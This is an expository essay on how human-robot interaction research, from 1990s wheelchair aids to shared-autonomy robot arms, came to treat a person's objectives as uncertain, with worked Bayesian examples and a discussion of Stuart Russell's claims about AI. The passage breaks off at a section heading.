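# How human-robot interaction research came to treat human objectives as uncertain, and what that suggests for general AI

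## Fixed objectives, uncertain objectives, and the claim about human-robot interaction

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work with people, around them or on their behalf. One part of the field studies what a robot should do when it does not know what the person wants, a problem that most of artificial intelligence leaves out. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may want the cup on the table or the bowl beside it, but the arm's software receives only the joystick signal. Since the 1990s, researchers have built robots that infer a person's goal from joystick inputs, pushes, choices and words. Some start helping while the goal is still uncertain.

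Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has pointed to this research as evidence that a machine can be useful without complete information about its objective. He would like all AI to work this way. How strongly the robotics research supports his view depends first on what he means by a fixed objective.

### The standard model

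An objective is what a machine should achieve, written as a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise. In most of AI, the designer writes the objective and the machine optimises it. Russell calls this the standard model, and *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the thinking behind it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A route planner is given a destination and a cost for every road, and searches for the lowest-cost route. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, is given a reward function and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Outside AI, control theorists similarly minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected losses, and economists maximise utility or welfare.

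Robotics fit the same pattern, as Russell told an Estonian interviewer in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*: roboticists measured success by whether the robot lifted the cup or fried the egg. He also admitted that he had not noticed the shared assumption himself when he wrote the first edition of his textbook in the 1990s.

The assumption does little harm in a laboratory. A robot that can only roll along corridors may fail to bring a visitor in from the lift, but a person can foresee most of what it could do. Russell gave roughly this example in an interview summarised by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо — експерт із безпеки систем* (2026). The assumption causes more trouble on the road. In January 2020 Dorsa Sadigh, a human-robot interaction researcher at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people say they want self-driving cars to avoid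 collisions, but that this is only one of their many preferences. Very safe cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh had often sat behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Programmers can keep adding preferences to the list without ever completing it.

A machine with a fixed objective has no way to represent that the objective may be incomplete. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell observed that two of the most popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent contain no representation of their objective. The objective appears only in the reward signal that shapes them during training, so the finished agent has no explicit objective to be uncertain about.

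### Russell's alternative

The alternative starts from the fact that the objectives belong to people. A machine that acts for people will therefore normally be unsure what the objectives are. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can.
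2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it can learn about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell defines "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, commands, requests and permissions, as well as inaction and even the artefacts and social structures that people have built. One tool for interpreting it is inverse reinforcement learning, which he developed from 1998 onwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The standard model still applies as a special case when the designer can specify the objective completely and correctly, as in chess. This is not possible when recommending a medical treatment, because patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences that nobody fully knows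 beforehand. Russell finds it odd that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, yet kept assuming that it had perfect knowledge of the objective.

There is an obvious reply, and Russell makes it himself: why not just average? Write θ for whatever distinguishes one possible objective from another, b(θ) for the probability that the machine assigns to each, and R(a; θ) for the reward of action a if θ is the true objective. The average reward of an action is

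R̄(a) = Σ b(θ) R(a; θ), summed over all θ.

R̄ does not depend on the unknown θ, so it is an ordinary fixed objective. If the machine can never learn anything more about θ, it loses nothing by optimising R̄ in the standard way.

Suppose a robot can bring a person tea or coffee, and the person is equally likely to want either. The right drink is worth +10, the wrong one −10, and doing nothing 0. Tea and coffee each score 0 on average, so the robot may as well do nothing. If the person names the drink before the robot pours, the robot's average score rises to +10. The earlier averages cannot capture this gain because they were taken before the person answered. In general, if information is free, choosing after it arrives does at least as well on average as choosing before.

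So the averaging trick fails exactly when more evidence can still arrive, which is why Russell says the main difference between the two models is preference information that reaches the machine at "run-time". Learning an objective from people does not meet this condition by itself. A machine that learns a reward function from human data, freezes it, and then optimises it is back in the standard model once it is running.

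Some critics think Russell's alternative still holds too much fixed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that explicit uncertainty is a real structural improvement, but objects that being uncertain about which utility function a person has still presupposes that the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there may be no such function. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) groups cooperative learning under uncertainty with the other methods that assume a single human objective whose authority never changes. Russell himself lists changing preferences among the open problems. Both criticisms matter more for a general assistant that advises someone over years than for a robot arm at a table, because there is usually a plain fact about which cup a person is reaching for, and it seldom changes during the reach.

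### The claim about human-robot interaction

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin asked Russell whether anyone had built a machine learning system that achieves something useful while uncertain about its objective. Russell said yes, naming Sadigh, Chelsea Finn and Anca Dragan in human-robot interaction, and called that work "an independent thread". He explained that a robot near a person has to figure out what the person is trying to do, whether the robot's task is to help or only to stay out of the way.

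In that short answer, Russell claimed that such systems exist and work, and that roboticists came to them for their own reasons. His word alone doesn't establish either claim. Sadigh, the first person he named, had been more guarded a few months earlier, when she told Quanta Magazine that the work was "first attempts at formalizing the problem". "Independent" also needs qualifying in Dragan's case, because she was one of Russell's co-authors on the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows.

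Russell's next example was a frequent-flyer programme's question about whether the customer prefers an aisle or a window seat. The question would be unnecessary if the customer's objective were already known. The example is trivial, as Russell said. A seat form need not contain probabilities. It can have a blank field, and the software follows whatever answer the customer enters. If that is enough to make an objective uncertain, then any program with a settings page has an uncertain objective, so distinguishing the robots from the form requires a stricter criterion.

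Better evidence was available at the time, and it was much closer to what Wiblin was asking about. Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin had a two-armed robot that learned to set a table by watching a person. After one demonstration, it could not tell whether the fork belonged to the left of the plate or at that particular spot on the table, and it needed a few more demonstrations to find out. Niekum described the method as reasoning about distributions of goals that the person might have, and about the risk of acting on them.

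When Wiblin asked whether it would be hard to win people over to uncertain objectives, Russell predicted that there would be no public conversions. Within a few years, he said, everyone would claim to have thought so all along and would ask who had ever believed in fixed objectives. This prediction is hard to check because it concerns what people will say about their past views at least as much as what they build. Russell had just finished the fourth edition of his own textbook. He argues in its opening chapters that the standard model is wrong, but he conceded that all the technical material after them still assumes it. The search algorithms assume a known goal and known costs, and the Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model for choosing actions step by step, assume a known reward. Six years later, InternetUA reported that he was still arguing in public against the standard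 model, which suggests that he did not think he had won the argument.

### How a robot updates a belief

A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over possible objectives. The simplest kind of objective is a goal, such as which object the person wants the robot to grasp. Current notation is much the same from paper to paper: *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, writes b for the robot's belief before the person acts and b⁺ for the belief afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. If the person takes action a, then

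b⁺(θ) = P(a | θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) b(θ′), summed over all θ′.

Each possible objective gains or loses probability depending on how likely the action would be under it. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The difficult term is P(a | θ), the chance that a person with objective θ would do a. The robot needs a model of people to fill it in, and the usual choice is the noisily rational person, also called the Boltzmann model:

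P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′; θ)), summed over all available actions a′.

Q(a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, if θ is what they want. In this model, people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, and β sets how reliably they do so. They act at random when β = 0, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that they always choose the best action in the limit as β goes to infinity.

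Suppose a cup (goal A) is on the left of the table and a bowl (goal B) is on the right, and the robot starts by giving each goal a probability of 0.5. The person can push the joystick left or right. A push towards the object they want earns one more unit of reward than a push away from it, and β = 1. In the model, a left push is then e (about 2.72) times as likely under goal A as under goal B. After one left push, the robot's belief in A rises to e / (e + 1), or 0.73. A second left push multiplies the odds by e again, and the belief rises to e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. If the second push is to the right instead, it cancels the first and the belief returns to 0.5. With β = 2, a single left push raises the belief to 0.88, because the robot assumes the person is more likely to push towards the object they want.

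The robot's best next action depends on these probabilities. If the right object scores +10 and the wrong one −10, as with the drinks, going for the cup is worth 0 on average before any input, 4.6 after one push and 7.6 after two. Waiting for more evidence improves the odds of choosing correctly, but it takes time and leaves the person to do the work. Research on shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control one task together, is largely about how much the robot should help when it is only fairly sure of the person's goal, such as at the 0.73 probability after one push.

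Researchers have applied the same arithmetic to people walking. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that tracks a person's position and treats each step towards a task location as evidence for that task. It then takes the most probable task as the person's intent, replacing the belief with a point estimate, or single best guess. Early guesses can easily be wrong. In a simulation in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a person sets off in a direction that fits two of three goals. The probability of the third goal falls at once, but the probability of the other goal the person does not want rises for a while because the first steps also fit it.

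Inferring people's objectives from their behavior works only as well as the robot's model of how people choose. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. The Boltzmann model guards against this mistake by allowing for noise in people's choices, but it never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. Lowering β can at most make all actions equally likely. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) makes this objection and proposes a risk-aware model of people, which distorts probabilities and rewards as psychologists have found people do. Without such a model, a robot may mistake someone's attitude to risk for a different objective.

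*LESS is More* (Bobu and Scobee, 2020) raised a separate problem with the Boltzmann model. The model comes from econometrics, where people choose among a few distinct options, but a moving arm can follow infinitely many slightly different paths. If a hundred near-identical paths count as a hundred options, together they take probability that should go to one distinctive path. *LESS is More* proposed a model that accounts for the distances between paths. It explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model in a user study, and its inferences were more accurate in toy problems where the researchers knew the true objective.

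Researchers call the general problem misspecification, meaning that the true objective, or the way the person really behaves, is not among the possibilities the robot considers. In the table example, suppose the person wants a spoon that lies to the left of the cup and is missing from the robot's list. Two left pushes still bring the robot's belief that the person wants the cup to 0.88. The calculation is correct, but the robot hands over the wrong object with some confidence.

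### What would count as adoption

Inferring objectives is a small part of human-robot interaction research. The field's main annual conference, HRI, brings together robotics, human-computer interaction, human factors, AI, engineering, and the social and behavioural sciences. The call for its 2026 meeting, on the HRI website, invited design, behavioural, theoretical and methodological work as well as technical work. A researcher who studies whether patients trust a hospital robot may never write a reward function. The claim that "the field" adopted uncertain objectives can therefore apply only to researchers who build robots that must respond to what a particular person wants.

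Even for them, "adopted" could mean several things, and Russell set no standard in the interview. The standard below is new and has five requirements for a robot, though others might reasonably choose different ones.

1. Does it infer the objective from the person, or does the designer supply it?
2. Does it keep a belief over several possible objectives, or only a point estimate?
3. Does it update that belief during the task, or does all the learning happen beforehand?
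4. Does it act on the whole belief, weighing each possible objective by its probability, or only on the likeliest one?
5. Can its remaining uncertainty make it ask the person a question, or yield when the person tries to stop or correct it?

A robot can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it computes a probability for each possible objective but then discards all but the most likely one, it passes the second test and fails the fourth. A robot can also weigh every possibility correctly but have no way to ask which is right, so it fails the third test, which is Russell's run-time condition. Without that condition, the averaging argument applies, and the robot might as well have a fixed objective.

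The second and fifth matter most for safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects them. It argues that when the supervising person is only boundedly rational, a machine must explicitly model its uncertainty about that person's utility to remain under supervision. A single confident prediction, such as a standard neural network produces, gives the machine no reason to defer. The argument is theoretical and concerns a machine that learns from stated preferences, so it cannot show that a robot with a belief about a person's objective will yield when someone grabs its arm.

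Passing all five tests would not make a robot useful, either. It could update its belief about the user's objective correctly and still annoy the user with too many questions. User studies are needed to find out whether people finish tasks faster with such a robot and whether they like working with it.

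## Guessing what the operator intends, from the 1990s to 2012

The earliest aids for people steering robots fail the first of the five tests because they do not infer what the person wants. In 1993 Louis Rosenberg described virtual fixtures, software constraints that guide an operator's hand as a ruler guides a pencil. The software splits each command into a part along a permitted path and a part perpendicular to it, then removes or weakens the perpendicular part. If the path is horizontal and the operator pushes three units right and one unit up, a fixture that removes the perpendicular part moves the robot three units right. Surgical robots often use such fixtures.

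Unlike virtual fixtures, which take force away, potential fields add it. The designer gives each obstacle an imaginary push and each useful place an imaginary pull, and the software adds these to the operator's command. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, cite Aigner and McCarragher (1997) for fields that pull users towards goals, and Crandall and Goodrich (2002) for fields that push them away from obstacles. If every goal pulls at once, the software doesn't need to infer which one the operator intends to reach. But a cup's pull is then just as strong when the operator is reaching past it for a bowl.

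A virtual fixture has a similar drawback when the operator wants to leave the line. Li and Okamura (2003) combined fixtures with software that uses a hidden Markov model to recognise what the operator is doing at each moment. Aarno and Kragic (2008) also used hidden Markov models to recognise intentions. In such a model, the operator's intention is a hidden state that can change over time, and the software can measure only the movements that depend on it.

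Suppose the operator is either following the line or leaving it, and keeps the same intention from one moment to the next with probability 0.9. An operator who is following the line pushes sideways with probability 0.2, and one who is leaving it does so with probability 0.7. The software initially assigns probability 1 to following. Before each movement, it updates the probabilities to allow for a change of intention, which at the first step puts the probability of leaving at 0.1. A sideways push raises it to 0.28, and a second one raises it to 0.63, at which point the software might release the fixture. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step for changes of intention, which the cup-and-bowl calculation did not need because the goal there stayed the same.

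A model like this labels movements. It has no reward function, so the robot can't use it to calculate which kind of help would be most valuable to the operator. A programmer has to decide separately what the robot should do for each label.

### One wheelchair, step by step

Engineers working on powered wheelchairs had a pressing reason to estimate intentions. Many users have unsteady hands or slow reactions, and a doorway leaves little room for error. An autonomous wheelchair could steer itself through, but in 2008 Carlson and Demiris complained in *Human-Wheelchair Collaboration Through Prediction of Intention and Adaptive Assistance* that such designs treated the human as "little more than a precious piece of cargo". They wanted the driver to keep as much control as possible, so their software had to work out where the driver was going without asking.

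They put a tablet computer between the joystick and the motors. A camera on the chair looked up at markers on the ceiling and located the chair to within 5 centimetres and 2 degrees. The test room had two narrow doorways, and the driver could head for either one or simply drive around the office. For each doorway, the software continuously computed a confidence value, which simplifies to

C = exp(−d) × exp(−2|e| / π),

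where d is the distance to the doorway and e is the angle, in radians, between the chair's heading and the direction of the doorway. Confidence is highest when the chair is close to the door and pointing straight at it.

The software gave no help when its confidence was below 0.2, because the driver might not want either door. Above 0.2, it assumed the driver's goal was the doorway with the higher value. If d is in metres, a chair pointing straight at a door reaches 0.2 about 1.6 metres away, while a chair travelling at right angles to that direction has to come within about 0.6 metres.

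Once the software had a goal, it drew a safe path through the middle of the doorway, extending 60 centimetres on each side, and gently steered the chair towards the start of it. A driver who wanted to go elsewhere could push hard against the steering. The chair then turned away, the confidence fell, and the driver regained full control. After the chair reached the start of the path, the driver could no longer leave it sideways, but still set the speed and could reverse out. Normal control returned when the confidence dropped below 0.2 on the far side.

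The confidence values need not add up to 1, and they depend only on the chair's present position and heading, so they don't amount to a belief. Someone who has driven steadily towards a door for ten seconds gets the same value as someone who has just turned to face it. The software also discards the lower value before acting. But it partly passes the fifth test, because it yields to a driver who resists early enough.

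Seventeen people drove through one of the doors with and without help. The help brought them closer to the safe path in over three quarters of cases, and the average improvement was statistically significant, although the assisted chair took about twice as long. Measuring closeness to that path favours the software, which was steering along it. Better evidence for the help is that it kept the chair further from the doorframe on average. The experiment was a weak test of guessing intentions, because everyone was told to use the same door. None of the seventeen was a disabled wheelchair user, and Carlson and Demiris left testing with disabled users for later.

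Their later experiments put drivers under more strain. In *Increasing robotic wheelchair safety with collaborative control* (2010), a distracting second task made most participants crash when they drove unaided. With help, they drove safely and did better at the second task. In *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* (2012), Carlson and Demiris reported that unaided drivers had several collisions on a set route, while assisted drivers were safer and had a lower mental workload.

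Carlson and Demiris had expected assisted drivers to need less visual attention, but the eye-tracking data in *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction* suggested they needed more. *Collaborative control in human wheelchair interaction reduces the need for dexterity* found that assisted drivers made fewer corrective joystick movements, but warned that a badly designed aid could erode users' own abilities. A robot can therefore infer correctly which door someone wants and still help them too much.

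### Wheelchairs that kept a belief

Eric Demeester and his colleagues at the Catholic University of Leuven used Bayes' rule to infer what the operator intended. *Augmenting information from Brain-Computer Interfaces through Bayesian plan recognition* (Demeester, Hüntemann and colleagues, 2009) applied it to brain signals, an especially unreliable input. The user wore a cap with 64 electrodes and steered a simulated wheelchair by performing different mental tasks, such as imagining a hand movement or doing arithmetic. Twice a second, a classifier turned the brain signals into probabilities for the commands left, right and forward.

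The simulator had 24 possible destinations, which began with equal probabilities. Each update took three steps. The software first redrew the straight path to every destination from the chair's new position, carrying the probabilities over. Next, for each possible command, it worked out how probable each destination would be if the user had really meant that command. Finally, it averaged those answers, weighting each command by the probability from the classifier:

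P(destination | brain signal) = Σ P(destination | command) P(command | brain signal), summed over the commands.

Suppose the probability that the destination is the kitchen would be 0.8 after a left command and 0.2 after a right command. If the classifier gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, the weighted average for the kitchen is 0.56. Software that accepted the more likely command would have given it 0.8. Averaging keeps the software from assigning too high a probability to a destination when the command itself is uncertain.

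The software estimated the destination fairly well once the chair was close to it. From further away, it gave high probability to the right place or to some places near it. In this experiment, the simulator carried out whichever command the classifier rated most probable, while the software tracked the likely destination without using it to steer the chair.

Demeester's thesis, *User-Adapted Plan Recognition and Shared Control for Wheelchair Driver Assistance* (2007), had already set out three ways to steer based on a belief about the driver's plan. The software can choose the plan that best explains the driver's signals, or the plan that is most probable given both those signals and earlier expectations. The third option, a greedy POMDP, compares steering actions by their average value over all the plans, looking one step ahead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is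 a model of acting when part of the situation is hidden, here the driver's plan.

The options can lead to different actions. If the probability that the user is heading for a door on the left is 0.4, for a table straight ahead 0.35, and for a bookcase beside the table 0.25, picking the most probable plan sends the chair left. Averaging may favour going straight on, because the table and bookcase have a combined probability of 0.6. The Leuven group tried the averaging method in simulation and on a real wheelchair, so robotics researchers were already using the whole belief to choose actions before the alignment literature did.

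Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake (2008), in *POMDP-based Long-term User Intention Prediction for Wheelchair Navigation*, predicted further ahead, to destinations across an entire office floor. Their software learned from records of a user's routine which places the user visited and which way they pushed the joystick at each junction. It also measured how often the user's hand slipped. The reward was −1 for every move and +100 for arriving, but the software did not know the destination. A solver computed in advance the best action for each possible belief about where the user was going. After every joystick input, the software updated its belief and the chair drove itself to the next junction.

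This wheelchair passes the first four tests, at least on a small map with six destinations. The evidence that it worked is weak. It reached the right place in all 289 test journeys, but these were simulated and came from the same data used to train the model. Only a few example runs used the real wheelchair.

### An assistant that does not know the goal

At Oregon State University, Alan Fern, Prasad Tadepalli and colleagues were working on the same problem for software assistants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) models the user's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. The fullest version of the work is a journal article with the same title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014).

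In this model, called a hidden-goal Markov decision process, the user picks a goal from a known list, and then the user and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. It tries to maximise the user's total reward, and it may choose to do nothing. If it knew the goal, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. Because it doesn't, it must work out from the user's actions which of several similar-looking processes it is in. The model assumes the user acts without regard to the assistant, so it leaves out people who deliberately signal what they want.

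Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that finding the best help is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists expect no fast general method for such problems.

The proof turns a logical formula into a game. The user and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, with the user choosing at random. The hidden goal is to make one clause of the formula true. The assistant can be sure of succeeding only if it can make every clause true whatever the user does, so a fast method for optimal help would also solve a logic problem known to be PSPACE-complete.

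In that game the user's moves reveal nothing useful about the goal until it is too late. Real users usually reveal their goal much sooner, for example by reaching towards a cup. The theorem therefore still allows for useful assistants, but a designer who wants the best possible help in every situation should expect the computing time to become unmanageable, and will probably have to settle for an approximation.

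Fern and colleagues then studied a simpler case in which the user can ignore unsuitable help without penalty. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers one piece of help, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. The user accepts it if it suits the goal, which earns one point, and otherwise ignores it. Finding the optimal help is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is random. But a greedy policy, which offers the help most likely to suit the user's goal given the goals still possible, has a performance guarantee.

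The guarantee follows from what a refusal reveals. If the user rejects the offer and does something else, every goal that the offer suited is ruled out. The goals that remain must suit the user's actual choice, and they cannot hold more than half the previous probability, or the greedy policy would have offered help with that choice instead. Each mistake therefore at least halves the remaining probability. If the true goal began with probability p, then after n mistakes

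p ≤ (1/2)ⁿ, so n ≤ log₂(1/p).

With eight equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most three wrong offers. With the 226 folders in one of the team's experiments, it would make at most seven if all were equally likely. The average number of mistakes is the policy's regret compared with an assistant that knows the goal. This average cannot exceed the entropy of the starting probabilities, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty. Fern and colleagues constructed a case where every policy averages at least half of log₂ of the number of goals in mistakes, so no policy could do much better in general.

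This is a strong result for a folder menu. It applies less well to robots, because a wheelchair that steers towards the wrong door or an arm that grabs the wrong cup does leave the user worse off. The guarantee also requires the user's real goal to be on the list, and Fern and colleagues' assistant had no way to discover goals the designer had left out.

They tested approximate methods on twelve computer science graduate students. In one game the students moved through a seven-by-seven grid, opening doors to reach an object. Depending on the method, the assistant saved them 51 or 55 per cent of the actions a perfect player would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and knowing the goal 78 per cent. In a cooking game the savings were 54 and 64 per cent. The team did not allow the assistant to pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that,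 so a rule supplied by the designer prevented the worst mistakes, rather than the assistant's own uncertainty.

In simulations of the door game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but increased the time for each decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. One of the faster methods scored each action by averaging its value over the possible goals, as though the assistant would learn the true goal immediately afterwards. Shared-autonomy researchers later used this shortcut often, under the name hindsight optimization. It assigns no value to gathering information, so an assistant using it would never choose to ask a question, and the experiments gave the assistant no questions to ask.

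### Where the inference tools came from

Fern and colleagues' assistant used the noisily rational model to interpret behaviour, with K in place of β. The assistant started with that general model and adjusted it to each user's habits as it observed more of their actions.

AI researchers had been developing the same kind of inference for rewards in general. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward functions would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. There are always too many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Their algorithms produced a single reward function, so they would fail the second test, which requires a belief over several objectives.

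In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir represented the machine's belief as a probability distribution over reward functions. They used the noisily rational model to compute how probable the observed actions were under each reward function, and drew samples from the resulting distribution. They also proved that the policy that does best on average across this distribution is the one that is optimal for the average reward. This is the same averaging argument as before, and it applies when the machine expects no further evidence.

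*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, changed the model of behaviour by assigning probabilities to whole paths, with higher-reward paths exponentially more likely. If three routes home are equally good, and one leaves the main road at once while the other two share a first turning, a model that chooses action by action gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. Ziebart's model gives each route a third. The probabilities of equally good routes therefore no longer depend on how the roads branch, but the model is open to the later objection in *LESS is More* that near-identical paths should not each count in full.

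Ziebart's model also gives a simple test for destinations. The evidence against a destination is roughly the detour, which is the cost so far plus the lowest remaining cost, minus the lowest cost from the start. Suppose a pedestrian starts 10 metres from each of two doors, walks 4 metres, and is then 6 metres from the first door and 9 metres from the second. At a cost of one unit per metre, the detour is 0 for the first door and 3 for the second, so the walk is about e³, or 20, times as probable if the pedestrian wants the first door. In 2009 Ziebart and colleagues used such predictions to estimate where pedestrians would be at each moment, so that a robot could plan a path around them. By 2012 Bandyopadhyay and colleagues had a robot avoiding pedestrians with a POMDP over all their possible goals, and Javdani and colleagues report that this worked better than acting on the most likely goal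 alone.

Cognitive scientists used similar mathematics to explain how people understand one another. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a simple figure moving through a maze and asked which of several goals it was heading for. A Bayesian model in which the figure planned its route more or less rationally produced answers close to the participants' own. In the first experiment, the version that matched their answers best allowed the figure to change its goal on the way, a possibility that most designers of robot assistants ignored at the time.

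In 2020 Russell described robotics as an independent thread. Citations suggest this is partly right, since the groups working on uncertain goals borrowed from AI, but not from Russell's part of it. The nineteen references in Carlson and Demiris's 2008 paper cover wheelchairs, collision avoidance and plan recognition (a branch of AI that infers plans from actions), but not inverse reinforcement learning. Taha and colleagues cite AI research on POMDPs, and Demeester and colleagues cite a survey of plan recognition, but neither paper cites Russell's work on rewards. Even in 2014, Fern and colleagues discussed plan recognition and learning from demonstration as related work without mentioning inverse reinforcement learning. These groups began treating goals as uncertain because they wanted to help someone through a door or into a folder.

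The Carnegie Mellon work has different origins. Control theorists had studied the inverse problem since Rudolf Kalman posed a version of it in 1964, but Ziebart's 2008 paper takes the term "inverse reinforcement learning" and much of its starting point from Ng and Russell. Javdani and colleagues report that many successful shared-autonomy systems later used Ziebart's method to predict users' goals. Two of those colleagues, Andrew Bagnell and Siddhartha Srinivasa, had also co-written the 2009 pedestrian paper.

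## Shared autonomy: helping before the goal is known, 2012 to 2018

A robot hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but a joystick usually controls only two or three of those movements at a time. Someone picking up a bottle has to move the hand, press a button that changes what the joystick controls, turn the hand, and then change back. Herlant and colleagues (2016) report that these mode changes take about 17 per cent of the time. A robot that could tell which object the person wanted could turn the hand itself.

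The Carnegie Mellon researchers' work on pedestrians had already given them the mathematics for inferring a person's goal. They still had to decide how much a robot should do based on an inference that might be wrong. Their first robots picked the most likely goal and helped more as confidence in it grew. By 2015 they had a robot arm that helped towards every possible goal at once.

### Mixing the person's command with the robot's

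Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave the earlier approach a general form, which they called policy blending. At each moment there are two commands. U is the movement the person asks for, and P is the movement the robot would make on its own towards the goal it has predicted. The robot carries out the mixture

(1 − α)U + αP,

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the robot simply obeys, and at α = 1 it ignores the person. Many older aids turn out to be special cases. In a potential field, P is the push or pull of the field and α never changes. In a virtual fixture, P is the person's own command with the sideways part removed, and α sets how stiff the fixture is.

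The robot needs a goal before it can work out P. The simplest predictor picks the object nearest to the hand. A better one also takes into account where the hand started and compares how much of a detour its path would be for each object, as Ziebart's model did for pedestrians. With either predictor, the robot keeps only the most likely goal and plans a path to it.

How much it then helps depends on its confidence in that goal. In their experiments Dragan and Srinivasa used a measure based on distance,

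c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose D is 40 centimetres, α equals c, and the person pushes straight ahead while the robot's path leads to the right. At 30 centimetres from the object, α is 0.25, and the hand moves three parts ahead for every one part right. At 10 centimetres the proportions are reversed. The measure is simple, but someone reaching past the cup for the bowl gets more and more unwanted help with the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa noted that a designer could use the predicted goal's probability instead.

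Blending can also bring the hand to a halt. When α is one half, the two commands cancel if the person pushes left and the robot's path leads equally far to the right. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can escape by pushing differently, unless the robot opposes every possible input with exactly the strength needed to cancel it.

They tested eight students, who steered the robot arm by moving their own arms while a sensor tracked them. In each trial, the student had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the trials, the researchers told the robot which object was right. In the other half, the robot predicted the nearer object until the student's movements came closer to the other. The robot's help was either timid, with a cap on α, or aggressive, with the robot taking over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

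A task took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30. Aggressive help added 19 seconds overall in an experiment designed so that the robot was wrong half the time. But when the task was hard and the prediction was correct, every student was faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. They also found that when the arm set off towards the wrong object, students tended to pull against it quickly, which lowered the robot's confidence in its prediction and gave them back control.

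The students mostly preferred the faster mode, but on easy tasks some chose the timid mode although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without noticing that they had stopped steering. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded from this study, in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, that the right mixture depends on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and who the user is.

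Later researchers called these methods predict-then-act. Judged by the five tests of adoption, such a robot infers the goal and can keep a belief about it during the task, but it fails the fourth test because it discards every goal but one before deciding how to move.

### When the average is worse than either command

Averaging two commands is safe only if the movements between them are safe too. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a post, and the driver steers left while the software steers right. Either command would avoid the post, but their average would send the wheelchair straight into it.

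Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the fault to the assumption that the probability distributions over what the driver and the software might do each have a single peak. He showed that linear blending follows from a fuller model of both only under that assumption. Near the post, the driver can reasonably pass on either side, so a realistic distribution has two peaks with a gap between them. Trautman also proved that blending is in general suboptimal when safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator all count. A designer can avoid the collision by making the software plan on whichever side the driver has chosen, which means using the driver's command during planning instead of adding the two commands together afterwards.

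Predict-then-act also works poorly on a crowded table. If five objects stand close together, none stands out as the likely goal until the hand has almost reached it, and by then the person has done most of the work. Kris Hauser (2013) dealt with this by planning for all the possible goals. His software predicted the type of movement the person was making and where it would end, chose the path with the lowest expected cost over those predictions, followed it briefly, and planned again with updated probabilities.

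To keep planning fast, Hauser minimized the expected squared distance to the goal, which is lowest at the probability-weighted average of the goal positions. If a cup at −1 has probability 0.6 and a bowl at +1 has probability 0.4, the best position for the hand by this measure is −0.2, where there is nothing to pick up. Frequent replanning limits the harm, since the probabilities usually shift before the hand gets there. However, Hauser's method computed each plan as if no further information would arrive.

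### Helping towards every goal at once

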